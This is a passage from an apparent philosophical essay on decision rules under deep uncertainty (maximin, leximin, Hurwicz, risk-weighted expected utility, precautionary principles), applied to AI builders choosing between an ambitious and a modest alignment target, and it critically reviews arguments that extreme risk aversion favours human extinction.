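*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. In the running example, they disagree when x is between −100 and −30. If x is −60, the ambitious target's largest regret is 40, because it is 40 points worse than the modest target in the near-miss state. The modest target's largest regret is 70, from missing eutopia. Minimax regret therefore selects the ambitious target, while maximin selects the modest one because its worst outcome is better.

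When x is below −100, the ambitious target has both the better worst outcome and the better best outcome. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains, Hurwicz proved that the ambitious target must then be favoured by every rule whose rankings are consistent, respect dominance, and do not depend on how the states are labelled or how finely they are divided. Under these rules, it makes no difference that the modest target does better in the second state.

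### Breaking the tie at −100

With x at −100, the outcomes of each target, sorted from worst to best, are:

| | Worst | Second worst | Third worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target | −100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Modest target | −100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The two targets have equal worst outcomes and equal second-worst outcomes. Leximin selects the modest target because its third-worst outcome is 30, against 0 for the ambitious target. The comparison stops there, so the result would be the same if eutopia were worth a million instead of 100.

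Leximin selects the modest target because of the state in which only the modest attempt succeeds. Without that state, the sorted outcomes are −100, 0 and 100 for the ambitious target and −100, 0 and 30 for the modest one. Leximin must then select the ambitious target, because it is at least as good as the modest one in every remaining state and better in one. The probability of the deleted state makes no difference, so leximin selects the modest target even if the chance that only the modest attempt would succeed is one in a billion.

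Under Hurwicz's rule, the ambitious target still scores 100 − 200w, while the modest target now scores 30 − 130w. The ambitious target leads by 70 × (1 − w), which is positive for any w below 1. Because the two targets have equally bad worst outcomes, any weight on the best outcome, however small, favors the ambitious one. Minimax regret also selects the ambitious target, whose largest regret is 30, against 70 for the modest one. Both rules still select the ambitious target if the builders delete the second state.

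The tie-breakers disagree because they treat the outcomes above the worst one differently. Under leximin, avoiding extinction in the second state takes priority over gaining eutopia in the first, however large the gain. Under minimax regret, the builders compare the two benefits, 30 for avoiding extinction and 70 for gaining eutopia. Under Hurwicz's rule, they ignore the second state because its outcomes, 0 and 30, don't change either target's best or worst outcome. They would still choose the ambitious target if there were a hundred more states in which only the modest attempt succeeded.

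A builder with probabilities could break the tie in another way. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes rules that give the worst outcome infinite weight but still give every other outcome some weight. If the worst outcomes are equal, the rest decide. In one version, the weight on the outcomes in the best part of the distribution, with total probability P, is:

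R(P) = −ln(1 − P)

The ambitious target has a 0.50 chance of 100, which contributes 100 × R(0.50), or about 69. The modest target has a 0.80 chance of 30, which contributes 30 × R(0.80), or about 48. Outcomes of 0 add nothing, and the near misses cancel because they have the same value and probability. The ambitious target therefore scores higher. It also scores higher in a second version, where R(P) = tan(πP/2), but only by 100 to 92. A person can thus give absolute priority to the worst case and still reject leximin's choice.

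Easwaran traces leximin to a single-minded focus on avoiding bad outcomes. Maskin gives a formal argument for it that applies to people who can only rank outcomes. He requires that an option rank higher if it is better in some state and no worse in any other, and that adding a state in which all the options are equally good change nothing. Leximin and its mirror image, which starts from the best outcome instead of the worst, are the only rules that satisfy these requirements along with some basic conditions. Anyone who accepts them all but is not always guided by the best outcome is left with leximin. The proof also requires the ranking to have infinitely many levels, which is demanding for someone who has only four kinds of future in mind.

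### How leximin depends on the list of states

Maskin's second requirement partly protects leximin against arbitrary descriptions. If the builders list ten kinds of wide miss instead of one, they add nine zeros to each target, which doesn't change the comparison. When x is −100, no way of splitting the four states changes which target leximin recommends, because the ambitious target also ends in extinction in the second state and so always has more zeros than the modest one.

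Trouble starts when each target has near misses of its own. Suppose the builders replace the fourth state with two:

| | Only the ambitious attempt is a near miss | Only the modest attempt is a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target | −100 | 0 |
| Modest target | 0 | −100 |

The sorted outcomes are now −100, 0, 0, 0 and 100 for the ambitious target and −100, 0, 0, 30 and 30 for the modest one. Leximin still selects the modest target. Suppose someone divides the modest target's near miss into two cases, one in which a cruel owner misuses the AI and one in which the AI runs vast numbers of suffering simulations. The modest target's second-worst outcome is now −100, while the ambitious target's is 0, so leximin selects the ambitious target. If someone then divides the ambitious target's near miss into three cases, such as sign flips, badly built minds and threats, leximin selects the modest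 target again.

The choice therefore goes against whichever target has the longer list of disasters, and that list may be longer only because people have thought more about that target. Gustafsson considers a principled way to count states, which treats two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He expects this to produce an enormous number of states, since almost any difference would matter to some possible option. Nobody could count the near misses of each target this way.

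The *DiscriMin* rule, which Fortemps and Pirlot (2004) define in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, avoids the problem. It leaves out every state in which two options have equal outcomes, then compares the worst outcomes that remain. In the original table with x at −100, this leaves the first two states, and the modest target wins by 30 to 0. With separate near misses, both targets still have a worst outcome of −100, and dividing the states more finely doesn't break the tie.

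DiscriMin's stability comes with more ties, and those ties are not transitive. Suppose options A, B and C have outcomes (80, 40), (40, 50) and (50, 40) in two states. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C because they differ only in the first state, where A does better. A builder who treats tied options as equally good would therefore contradict herself.

### Building neither

So far the builders have had to choose one of the two targets, but they might also build no advanced AI at all. If we include this option, the table needs a fifth state, in which a disaster unrelated to AI kills everyone whatever the builders do.

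| | An attempt at either target succeeds | Only an attempt at the modest target succeeds | An attempt at either target misses widely | A near miss occurs | An unrelated disaster kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Modest target | 30 | 30 | 0 | x | 0 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The worst outcome of building neither is 0, so maximin selects it whenever x is negative. At x = 0, building neither ties with the modest target under maximin, but leximin still selects building neither because its second-worst outcome is 15, compared with 0 for the modest target.

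Economists have found the same pattern in ordinary policy decisions. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies how a policymaker should use data that can't fully settle whether a new policy is better than the present one. It finds that maximin typically leads to a "no-data rule", under which the policymaker keeps the present policy whatever the data show. Likewise, builders in the running example who follow maximin would not change their choice if an experiment showed that near misses are a thousand times rarer than they had feared. Only evidence that near misses are impossible could change it.

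The other rules are less firmly attached to building neither, but the new option affects them in odd ways:

- *Minimax regret:* As with postponement earlier, adding the third option can reverse the choice between the two targets. If x is −60, the rule now selects the modest target instead of the ambitious one. If x is −100, it selects building neither.
- *Hurwicz's rule:* If x is −100, the rule selects the ambitious target when w is below about 0.46 and building neither when w is above it. It never selects the modest target, which has the same worst case as the ambitious one and a much lower best case.

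The result for Hurwicz's rule suggests that if a modest attempt can end as badly as an ambitious one, a cautious person has more reason to build nothing than to aim lower. This would be a problem for people who see the modest target as the cautious compromise.

The worst case of building neither is 0 only if nobody else builds advanced AI, which a single company can't guarantee. Governments acting together might stop all such work, but a later generation could restart it. The option in the table is therefore that nobody ever builds advanced AI, and that option may not be available to anyone.

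### Bostrom's argument that maximin means partying

The fifth state points to a more general problem. Bostrom argues that people can never rule out extinction, whatever they do. For example, a change in the physical state of empty space might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be about to destroy the Earth. If extinction is the worst outcome of every action, someone who follows maximin should choose the action that would be best if extinction were about to happen. Under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying "as if there were no tomorrow", a conclusion Bostrom finds tempting but implausible.

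Adding another option to the table, partying, shows how the argument works. Suppose that a world that does nothing but party neglects every danger and soon dies out, and that partying makes people enjoy their last year slightly more, which is worth 0.001. Partying is then worth 0.001 in every state, so maximin ranks it above building neither, which is worth 15 in four states and 0 in the fifth.

The argument depends on counting this small difference between extinctions. If every extinction is worth exactly 0, partying ties with building neither under maximin, and leximin selects building neither because its other outcomes are better. But the difference seems real, since a pleasant last year is better than a grim one. If the builders count it, leximin also favours partying.

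One reply is that extinction isn't the worst case. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that, on some theories of value, certain states are much worse than nonexistence. He says his classification of risks could include a level of "hellish severity", but he leaves it out of the paper. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) focuses on such outcomes and describes risks of suffering on a vast scale as the worst kind of existential risk. If such outcomes are possible, someone who follows maximin should prepare for them rather than for extinction. She might then spend her time making near misses impossible instead of partying as if it were the last night on Earth.

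The reply succeeds only if some available action makes the worst hell impossible. If none does, maximin favours whatever would be best if that hell were coming, such as enjoying the time that remains. Bostrom mentions hostile extraterrestrials as a possible threat even to a mature civilisation. If they could create a hell regardless of what humanity did, every human choice would have almost the same worst case.

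### When maximin favours extinction

Human extinction is the surest way to prevent the worst hells that humans or their AI would create, though other actions might also prevent them. Certain extinction is worth 0 in every state. Building neither lets people survive, and survivors could build a cruel AI or fall under a permanent regime of torture. If such a future is possible, building neither has a worst case below 0. Maximin then ranks certain extinction above every option that lets humanity go on, however good most of the possible futures are.

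In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*, Häyry (2022) revisits a similar argument about having children that he made in a short 2004 article. He took rationality to mean caution in the spirit of Rawls's maximin. The worst result of having a child is a miserable life, and every birth carries that risk, so he concluded that having children is always irrational. If everyone acted on this conclusion, humanity would die out.

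Häyry's argument has two weaknesses. First, he also describes his rule as minimising the probability of the greatest harm, which is a different rule from maximin and uses probabilities. Second, he counts only the harm to the child. Childless people can also have miserable lives, so if the parents' worst outcomes count, both choices may have the same worst case. The argument for extinction avoids the second weakness because extinction leaves no one who could suffer.

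Bostrom also accepts that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial, for example if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred. His condition is much stricter than maximin's, which requires only that the worse catastrophe could have occurred.

The extinction must be certain, however. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines someone who can give money to a fund for a long happy future or to a fund for a painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probabilities only slightly, so a long happy future, a long miserable one and an early extinction all remain possible. Maximin is therefore indifferent between the two gifts. (His own case for extinction uses a milder kind of risk aversion that takes account of probabilities.)

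One possible escape is for humanity to survive with the means to end its own existence. Bostrom suggests in another footnote that humanity should ideally acquire such means, so that people could use them in the unlikely event that they decide to after long deliberation. If people could always do so before a hell began, survival would have a worst case of about 0, and leximin would favour it because it also has better outcomes. But in a near miss, people have lost control to a powerful AI or a cruel ruler, who would be very unlikely to leave them that choice.

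A defender of maximin could also apply it only to options that let humanity survive. This gives the answer most people want, but the restriction needs a justification from outside the rule, such as a duty to past or future generations. And if that duty can outweigh the danger of the worst case, it is unclear why the prospect of eutopia could never outweigh it too.

### Three moral views

Whether extinction is the worst case is partly a moral question, and so is how near misses rank against each other. A change in moral view can therefore change which target maximin recommends.

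Suppose a near miss at the ambitious target contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness. A near miss at the modest target leaves a cruel ruler in charge of a large society, in which a comfortable majority enjoys 70 units of happiness and his victims endure 130 units of suffering. The value of each outcome is:

V = H − kS

H is the amount of happiness, S the amount of suffering, and k how heavily suffering counts compared with happiness. Assume that successful attempts lead to futures without suffering, and that if humanity survives without advanced AI, its future contains 20 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. With k at 1, that future is worth 15, as before.

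| Moral view | Near miss, ambitious target | Near miss, modest target | Worst case of building neither | Maximin's choice of target | Maximin's choice among all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is worse than extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie | Tie |
| Happiness and suffering count equally (k = 1) | −100 | −60 | 0 | Modest | Neither |
| Suffering has priority (k = 10) | −1,000 | −1,230 | −30 | Ambitious | Neither |

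On the view in the first row, no outcome has a value below 0. Someone might hold this view because she thinks human life has a value that no amount of suffering can cancel. Near misses then have no special importance, because extinction is the worst case for every option, and Bostrom's argument about partying applies in full.

If happiness and suffering count equally, a long future of misery is worse than extinction. Pettigrew uses a ranking of this kind. Under such a ranking, maximin selects the modest target over the ambitious one, because the happiness of the ruler's majority partly offsets his victims' suffering.

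When suffering has priority, that happiness counts for much less, and maximin selects the ambitious target once k exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3. Someone could accept a k that high without thinking that suffering matters more morally. Pettigrew notes that some people think the worst pain is further from neutral than the greatest pleasure is, which would have a similar effect on the numbers.

The third view also changes how extinction compares with ordinary life. With k at 10, survival without advanced AI is worth −30, so the worst case of building neither target is that humanity lives on in the usual way. Building neither still beats both targets, but certain extinction, at 0, beats all three options. This result holds even if no future is hellish. On a stricter view, such as the negative utilitarianism that Häyry says underlies his argument, only suffering counts, and any future with some suffering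 is worse than no future at all.

Expected value gives a steadier recommendation in this example. With the original probabilities, it favors the ambitious target on all three views, by 50 to 24 on the first, 48 to 22.8 on the second and 30 to −0.6 on the third. Different amounts of suffering could change this pattern, but the near misses get only 2% of the weight in these averages, whereas they determine what maximin recommends.

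A builder who is unsure which moral view is right can't easily use maximin to handle that uncertainty. If she treats each view as another state of the world, the view with the lowest numbers determines her choice, however unlikely she thinks that view is. Those numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing every value on the third view by 100 wouldn't change its rankings, but it would raise the values of its near misses to −10 and −12.3, and the view that counts happiness and suffering equally would then determine the choice between the targets.

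## Rules that give probabilities some weight

Someone who thinks maximin goes too far in ignoring probabilities can still give bad outcomes more weight than the expected-value rule does. The philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for doing so in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). The first is *ambiguity aversion*, where a chooser who can't settle on precise probabilities decides as if the unfavourable ones were correct. The second is *risk avoidance*, where she gives worse outcomes extra weight even if she knows exactly how likely they are.

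Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance can lead to different choices when the evidence improves. Suppose research established that a near miss has a probability of exactly 0.02. Builders who had been cautious only because of ambiguity would now choose the ambitious target, which scores 48 against the modest target's 24. Risk-avoidant builders might still choose the modest one. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for worst-case reasoning because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who defend such reasoning.

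Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* illustrates the same difference with three programmes that each add 1 point of expected value. "Existential insurance" lowers the probability of an outcome worth −100 by 0.01. An "existential lottery ticket" raises the probability of an outcome worth 100 by 0.01. A steady programme adds about 1 point to the ordinary outcome between them. A risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. A donor averse only to ambiguity doesn't care whether a programme makes the worst outcome less likely or the best outcome more likely. If the effects of the insurance and the lottery ticket are equally uncertain, she ranks them equally and prefers the steady programme to both.

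### Choosing by the lowest expected value

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes aversion as the attitude to ambiguity that researchers observe most often, and as one that seems reasonable. *Maxmin expected utility* turns it into a rule. The chooser lists every set of probabilities she considers reasonable, works out each option's expected value under each set, and scores the option by the lowest result:

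L(option) = the minimum of E(option) over all reasonable sets of probabilities

To apply this to the running example, let *q* be the uncertain probability of a near miss, and suppose that any increase in it comes out of the first state, in which both attempts succeed. That state then has a probability of 0.52 − q, and the expected values are:

- Ambitious target: 100 × (0.52 − q) − 100q = 52 − 200q
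- Modest target, with x = 0: 30 × (0.52 − q) + 30 × 0.30 = 24.6 − 30q

They are equal when q is about 0.16. Each extra percentage point of near-miss risk costs the ambitious target 2 points, one for the lost chance of eutopia and one for the near miss itself. Since both expected values fall as q rises, the lowest ones occur at the top of the range:

| Highest reasonable q | Ambitious target | Modest target, x = 0 | Modest target, x = −100 |
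|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 18.6 | −1.4 |

With x = 0, the rule selects the ambitious target if the upper bound on q is 0.10 and the modest one if it is 0.20. With x = −100, it selects the ambitious target in every row, and would do so until the upper bound reached about 0.39. Uncertainty about near misses therefore gives builders much less reason to choose the modest target if its near miss is as bad as the ambitious target's.

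The wider the range of probabilities the builders accept, the closer this rule comes to maximin. If they accept only one set of probabilities, they maximise expected value. If they accept every possible set, including one on which a near miss is certain, each target's lowest expected value is the value of its worst outcome, so the rule becomes maximin.

Always using the lowest figure may seem too pessimistic. Under *α-maximin*, the chooser mixes it with the highest:

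S(option) = α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value

This is Hurwicz's rule applied to expected values instead of outcomes. If q could be anything from 0 to 0.20 and x is 0, the scores are:

- Ambitious target: 52α + 12(1 − α) = 12 + 40α
- Modest target: 24.6α + 18.6(1 − α) = 18.6 + 6α

The ambitious target scores higher when α is above about 0.19. The builders would choose the modest one only if they put more than four fifths of the weight on the lowest expected values.

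In this table, α-maximin has the same effect as picking a single probability. For example, an α of 0.25 produces the same scores as a q of 0.15, so a critic could ask why the builders don't just adopt 0.15. The rule is more distinctive when each target has its own near misses. Suppose x is −100 and there is a 0.20 chance that exactly one of the two attempts would end in a near miss, but nobody knows which. The lowest expected values are again 12 and −1.4. The figure for the ambitious target assigns the whole 0.20 to that target, while the figure for the modest target assigns it all to the modest one, so no single set of probabilities produces both figures.

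### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own rule is *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU). The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, with a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If v₁ to vₙ are an option's outcomes from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as vᵢ, then:

REU = v₁ + r(P₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

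The *risk function* r turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases as the probability rises, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A common choice for a risk-avoidant person is r(p) = pᵏ with k greater than 1. With k = 2, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.25.

An ambitious attempt has a 0.98 chance of escaping a near miss and a 0.50 chance of reaching eutopia. A modest attempt has a 0.80 chance of reaching a middling future. With the original probabilities, the scores are:

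- Ambitious target: −100 + 100 × 0.98ᵏ + 100 × 0.50ᵏ
- Modest target, with x = 0: 30 × 0.80ᵏ
- Modest target, with x = −100: −100 + 100 × 0.98ᵏ + 30 × 0.80ᵏ

| k | Ambitious target | Modest target, x = 0 | Modest target, x = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.5 | 32.4 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| 10 | −18.2 | 3.2 | −15.1 |
| 100 | −86.7 | 0.0 | −86.7 |

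With x = 0, the choice switches to the modest target at a k of about 2.1. With x = −100, it switches at about 2.6. In the second case, the near misses have the same value and probability, so their terms cancel, leaving a comparison between 100 × 0.50ᵏ and 30 × 0.80ᵏ. A risk-avoidant builder then chooses the modest target because it is more likely to produce something better than extinction. How bad the near misses are doesn't affect this choice, so the switch would come at the same k if both were worth −1,000,000.

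As k grows, the weight on any probability below 1 approaches 0. In the limit, only the worst outcome counts, so the rule becomes maximin. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson likewise describes a maximally risk-averse person as valuing a gamble by its worst outcome. With x = −100, the targets tie under maximin, but the modest target is very slightly ahead for any finite k above 2.6.

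Someone can be averse to both risk and ambiguity. Buchak combines the rules by calculating an option's REU under each reasonable set of probabilities and then taking a weighted average of the lowest and highest results. Moderate risk aversion and moderate ambiguity aversion can together change a choice that neither would change alone. With x = 0, a k of 1.5 doesn't lead the builders to choose the modest target, nor does a range in which q is at most 0.10. But if builders with a k of 1.5 use the lowest REU in that range, they choose the modest target, which scores 18.3 against 12.6.

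### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Most of the people who would live with the builders' choice are not yet born. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) defends a rule for choosing on someone else's behalf, the *Risk Principle*. Under this rule, the chooser should use the other person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

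Buchak illustrates the idea with a car pool. A driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway. She doesn't need their permission to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to leave on time. Buchak admits she can't explain why caution should be the default, but she thinks this is how people ordinarily judge such cases.

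The principle can change a policy decision. In one of her examples, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of a climate disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of 500. Limiting emissions gives them a 1% chance of the disaster and otherwise 0. The expected values are −25 and −100 respectively, so a risk-neutral person would choose unrestricted industry. With k = 2.5, the scores are about −764 and −248, so limiting emissions is much better by this measure.

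Buchak suggests that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable risk avoidance. She calls the figure very speculative. For the power function, it corresponds to a k of about 2.6. Maximin is far more risk-avoidant than this, and Buchak considers it unreasonable because it gives no weight to the hope of doing well.

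At this limit, the modest target wins by 16.9 to 11.6 if x is 0. If x is −100, it wins by only 11.8 to 11.6, a margin far too small to rely on when the limit is a guess. So Buchak's principle clearly supports the modest target in this example only if its near miss is milder.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Risk avoidance can also make human survival look like a bad gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this possibility to challenge *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future for humanity. Pettigrew keeps longtermists' view of which outcomes are good but replaces their usual assumption, that people should maximise expected value, with risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

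His model has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life, and the last column shows each future's weight when k is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Early extinction | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 0.015 |
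| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

Under expected value, the happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the miserable one, because it is a hundred times as likely. With k at 1.5, the happy future's weight shrinks by a factor of more than 300 and the miserable future's weight rises by half, so the miserable future counts for almost five times as much as the happy one. The second future is worth too little to make up the difference, so survival as a whole scores worse than extinction. A donor who chooses by this rule should therefore support a charity working for a painless end to humanity over one working to prevent extinction.

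This value of k is not extreme. Pettigrew compares it to a birdwatcher who thinks that seeing about 35 new species for certain is as good as a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. He also finds that the result depends on how good the best future is, but not on the probability of extinction. With k at 1.5, the conclusion holds if the best future is up to 2.5 times as good as he assumed, and with k at 1.6, it holds if that future is up to 8 times as good.

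A k of 1.5 has no such effect in the running example, and both targets still rank well above certain extinction. Eutopia has a probability of 0.50 there rather than one in 100,000, so its weight falls only to 0.35. Certain extinction ranks above the ambitious target once k passes about 3.8. It ranks above the modest target once k passes about 5.1 if x is −100, but it never does if x is 0. Both thresholds exceed the limit Buchak suggests, but they would be lower if eutopia were less likely.

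Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a climber who leads seven others, all roped to her, and must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. Everyone agrees on how good and how likely the outcomes are, but three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that someone whose choice might harm others should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are risk-averse, so even a donor who doesn't mind risk might have to make a cautious choice about humanity's future.

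He doesn't endorse the conclusion. Many readers will see it as a reason to reject the longtermist view of value, or the idea that morality is only about outcomes, and he is agnostic about which lesson to draw. He says he hopes the paper won't lead anyone to redirect their giving.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give the most practical reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. People who worry about a long miserable future can work directly against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of such a future is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They add that trying to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely.

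This reply raises doubts about what people can actually do with Buchak's formula, but not about the formula itself. It is also useful to AI builders, because a risk-avoidant builder who dislikes both targets doesn't need to treat extinction as the safe option if she can make near misses less likely.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that the climbing example supports Pettigrew's principle. The leader may have to turn back simply because she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might be very cautious.

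A further difficulty is that today's choices affect what kind of people will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have a 50% chance of a very happy life and a 50% chance of a very unhappy one, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would be sure of a satisfied life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, she should have made the other choice, judged by that child's attitude to risk. The builders could face the same problem if a middling future made people bolder and eutopia made them more cautious.

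Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew respects people's risk attitudes in the wrong way, because he applies a cautious risk function to everyone's total welfare, which can go against what each person wants. Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, gives an example. One option gives Asa and Bea 2 units of welfare each. The other gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on the stock market. Both are cautious and want the first option. But the second always has the higher total, 5 rather than 4, so anyone who looks only at totals must choose it, however risk-averse they are.

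Pettigrew replies that the chooser owes people a justification for the risk function she uses, not for the final choice. Asa and Bea were each thinking about their own welfare, while the chooser was thinking about the total. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. He argues that if morality is only about producing good outcomes, it doesn't require the chooser to justify her risk function to anyone. And if she does owe people respect, it is hard to see how she can show it by overruling what they all prefer.

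The obvious fix is to apply each person's risk attitude to her own prospects and then add up the results. Mogensen argues that this fails for the long-term future, because a person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others. He also tests a version that first works out people's prospects within each possible population. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one of three states lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.56. The addition merges two states that the calculation had treated separately, and merging states can change REU.

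These replies weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. They are much weaker against a builder who applies her own risk-avoidant attitude to the value of whole futures.

### Plans that change along the way

Both families of rules can lead a person to make a plan that she will later want to abandon. Under REU, builders with a k of 2.15 and an x of 0 prefer the modest target by 18.6 to 18.3. Suppose a free test would reveal whether the third state holds, in which both attempts miss widely. If it holds, extinction follows either way and the choice doesn't matter. If it doesn't, the other probabilities rise in proportion, and the builders prefer the ambitious target by 29.4 to 28.4. They can therefore foresee that, after the test, they will choose the ambitious target whenever the choice matters. Before the test, they value that plan at only 18.3, so they have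 a reason to refuse the test and commit to the modest target.

In this table, the conflict arises only if k is between about 2.13 and 2.20. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example with a much larger gap. Civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With k = 2, this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity could end itself now, or wait to see whether it can also prevent civilisation on the other planet, which has a 50% chance of being feasible. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting could only add an option the chooser would want to use. Waiting scores lower because the new middle outcome, with both planets empty, reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

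Buchak has defended refusing free information on the ground that it might mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this defence doesn't help here, since waiting for a new option carries no such risk. They leave open whether the example is a good enough reason to give up REU.

Maxmin expected utility has a similar problem. Suppose the builders know that q is 0.10, so they prefer the ambitious target by 32 to 21.6. They can run a test that is equally likely to come out positive or negative. Near misses may be more common after one result than the other, but the builders have no idea which one or how strong the connection is. After either result, q could be anything from 0 to 0.20. The rule would then select the modest target by 18.6 to 12, so by their present standards the builders should avoid looking at the result.

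Stefánsson discusses the problem as it arises in a series of choices. With k = 2, a 50/50 gamble between losing 1 unit of welfare and gaining 2 scores −0.25, so a risk-avoidant planner refuses it. A bundle of three independent gambles of this kind scores about 0.09, so she would accept the bundle. But if the gambles come one at a time, she expects to refuse the last, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first. She can avoid this by being *resolute*, which means sticking to a plan even when she no longer prefers it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but institutions often bind themselves, for example with laws that stop politicians from changing a central bank's interest rate.

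An AI company could bind itself to a target in much the same way. But it couldn't use Stefánsson's bundling argument to justify the ambitious target, because he excludes gambles that could end in catastrophe. Someone who loses such a gamble may have no later gambles to make up for the loss.

### Setting the range and the risk function

The choice of target in the running example can depend on whether the highest reasonable value of q is 0.10 or 0.20, and maxmin expected utility doesn't specify which to use. The builders need a standard for how plausible a probability must be to count as reasonable, and sensible people will set it differently because evidence about near misses is scarce. With a very inclusive standard, the rule becomes maximin, and with a strict one it becomes expected value. Under α-maximin, the builders also have to choose α.

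REU avoids this problem when the builders have precise probabilities, but they still need a risk function. Buchak thinks people can hope to agree on probabilities by looking at the evidence, and on values by arguing about what is good, but she sees "little hope of converging on a unique risk-attitude". Her Risk Principle and Pettigrew's give different answers. Hers depends on her guess about the limits of reasonableness, and his depends on how much extra weight cautious people should get.

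Ordinary choices don't fully reveal a person's risk function either. Suppose the builders' choices about even gambles and 80% chances fit a k of 2. Those choices don't determine how much weight the builders should give to the worst 2% of possibilities. The power function gives these possibilities a weight of about 4%, so the ambitious target scores 21 and the modest one 19.2. If the builders gave them 10% instead, without changing the other weights, the ambitious target would score 15 and the builders would choose the modest one.

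## Precautionary principles and precautionary measures

Builders who can't agree on a range of probabilities or a risk function may still agree that they should take precautions. A precautionary principle requires them to act without waiting for proof of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

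### A harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report:

- *Harm:* the damage that an activity might cause.
- *Standard of evidence:* how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage.
- *Remedy:* what they should do about it, from funding research to banning the activity.

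Changing any part of a precautionary principle produces a new principle, and the choice of harm alone can matter a great deal. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) quotes a definition of catastrophes as "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". Under that definition, many ordinary wars are catastrophes, but a painless extinction may not be.

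Buchak distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. Under the strong version, it is a reason to take them, so people who can't rule out a serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it.

The weak version has little effect on the running example. It stops builders from dismissing near misses merely because none has happened yet. But they can give the near miss a probability of 0.02, find that it lowers the ambitious target's expected value by only 2 points, and go ahead. Turner and Hartzell describe a similar gap in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement. A polluter who takes no precautions still complies with its wording, so long as he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his reason.

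A strong version of the precautionary principle for AI might forbid any target that could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. When x is 0, it forbids the ambitious target and allows the modest one, which is also the maximin choice.

### When the principle forbids its own remedy

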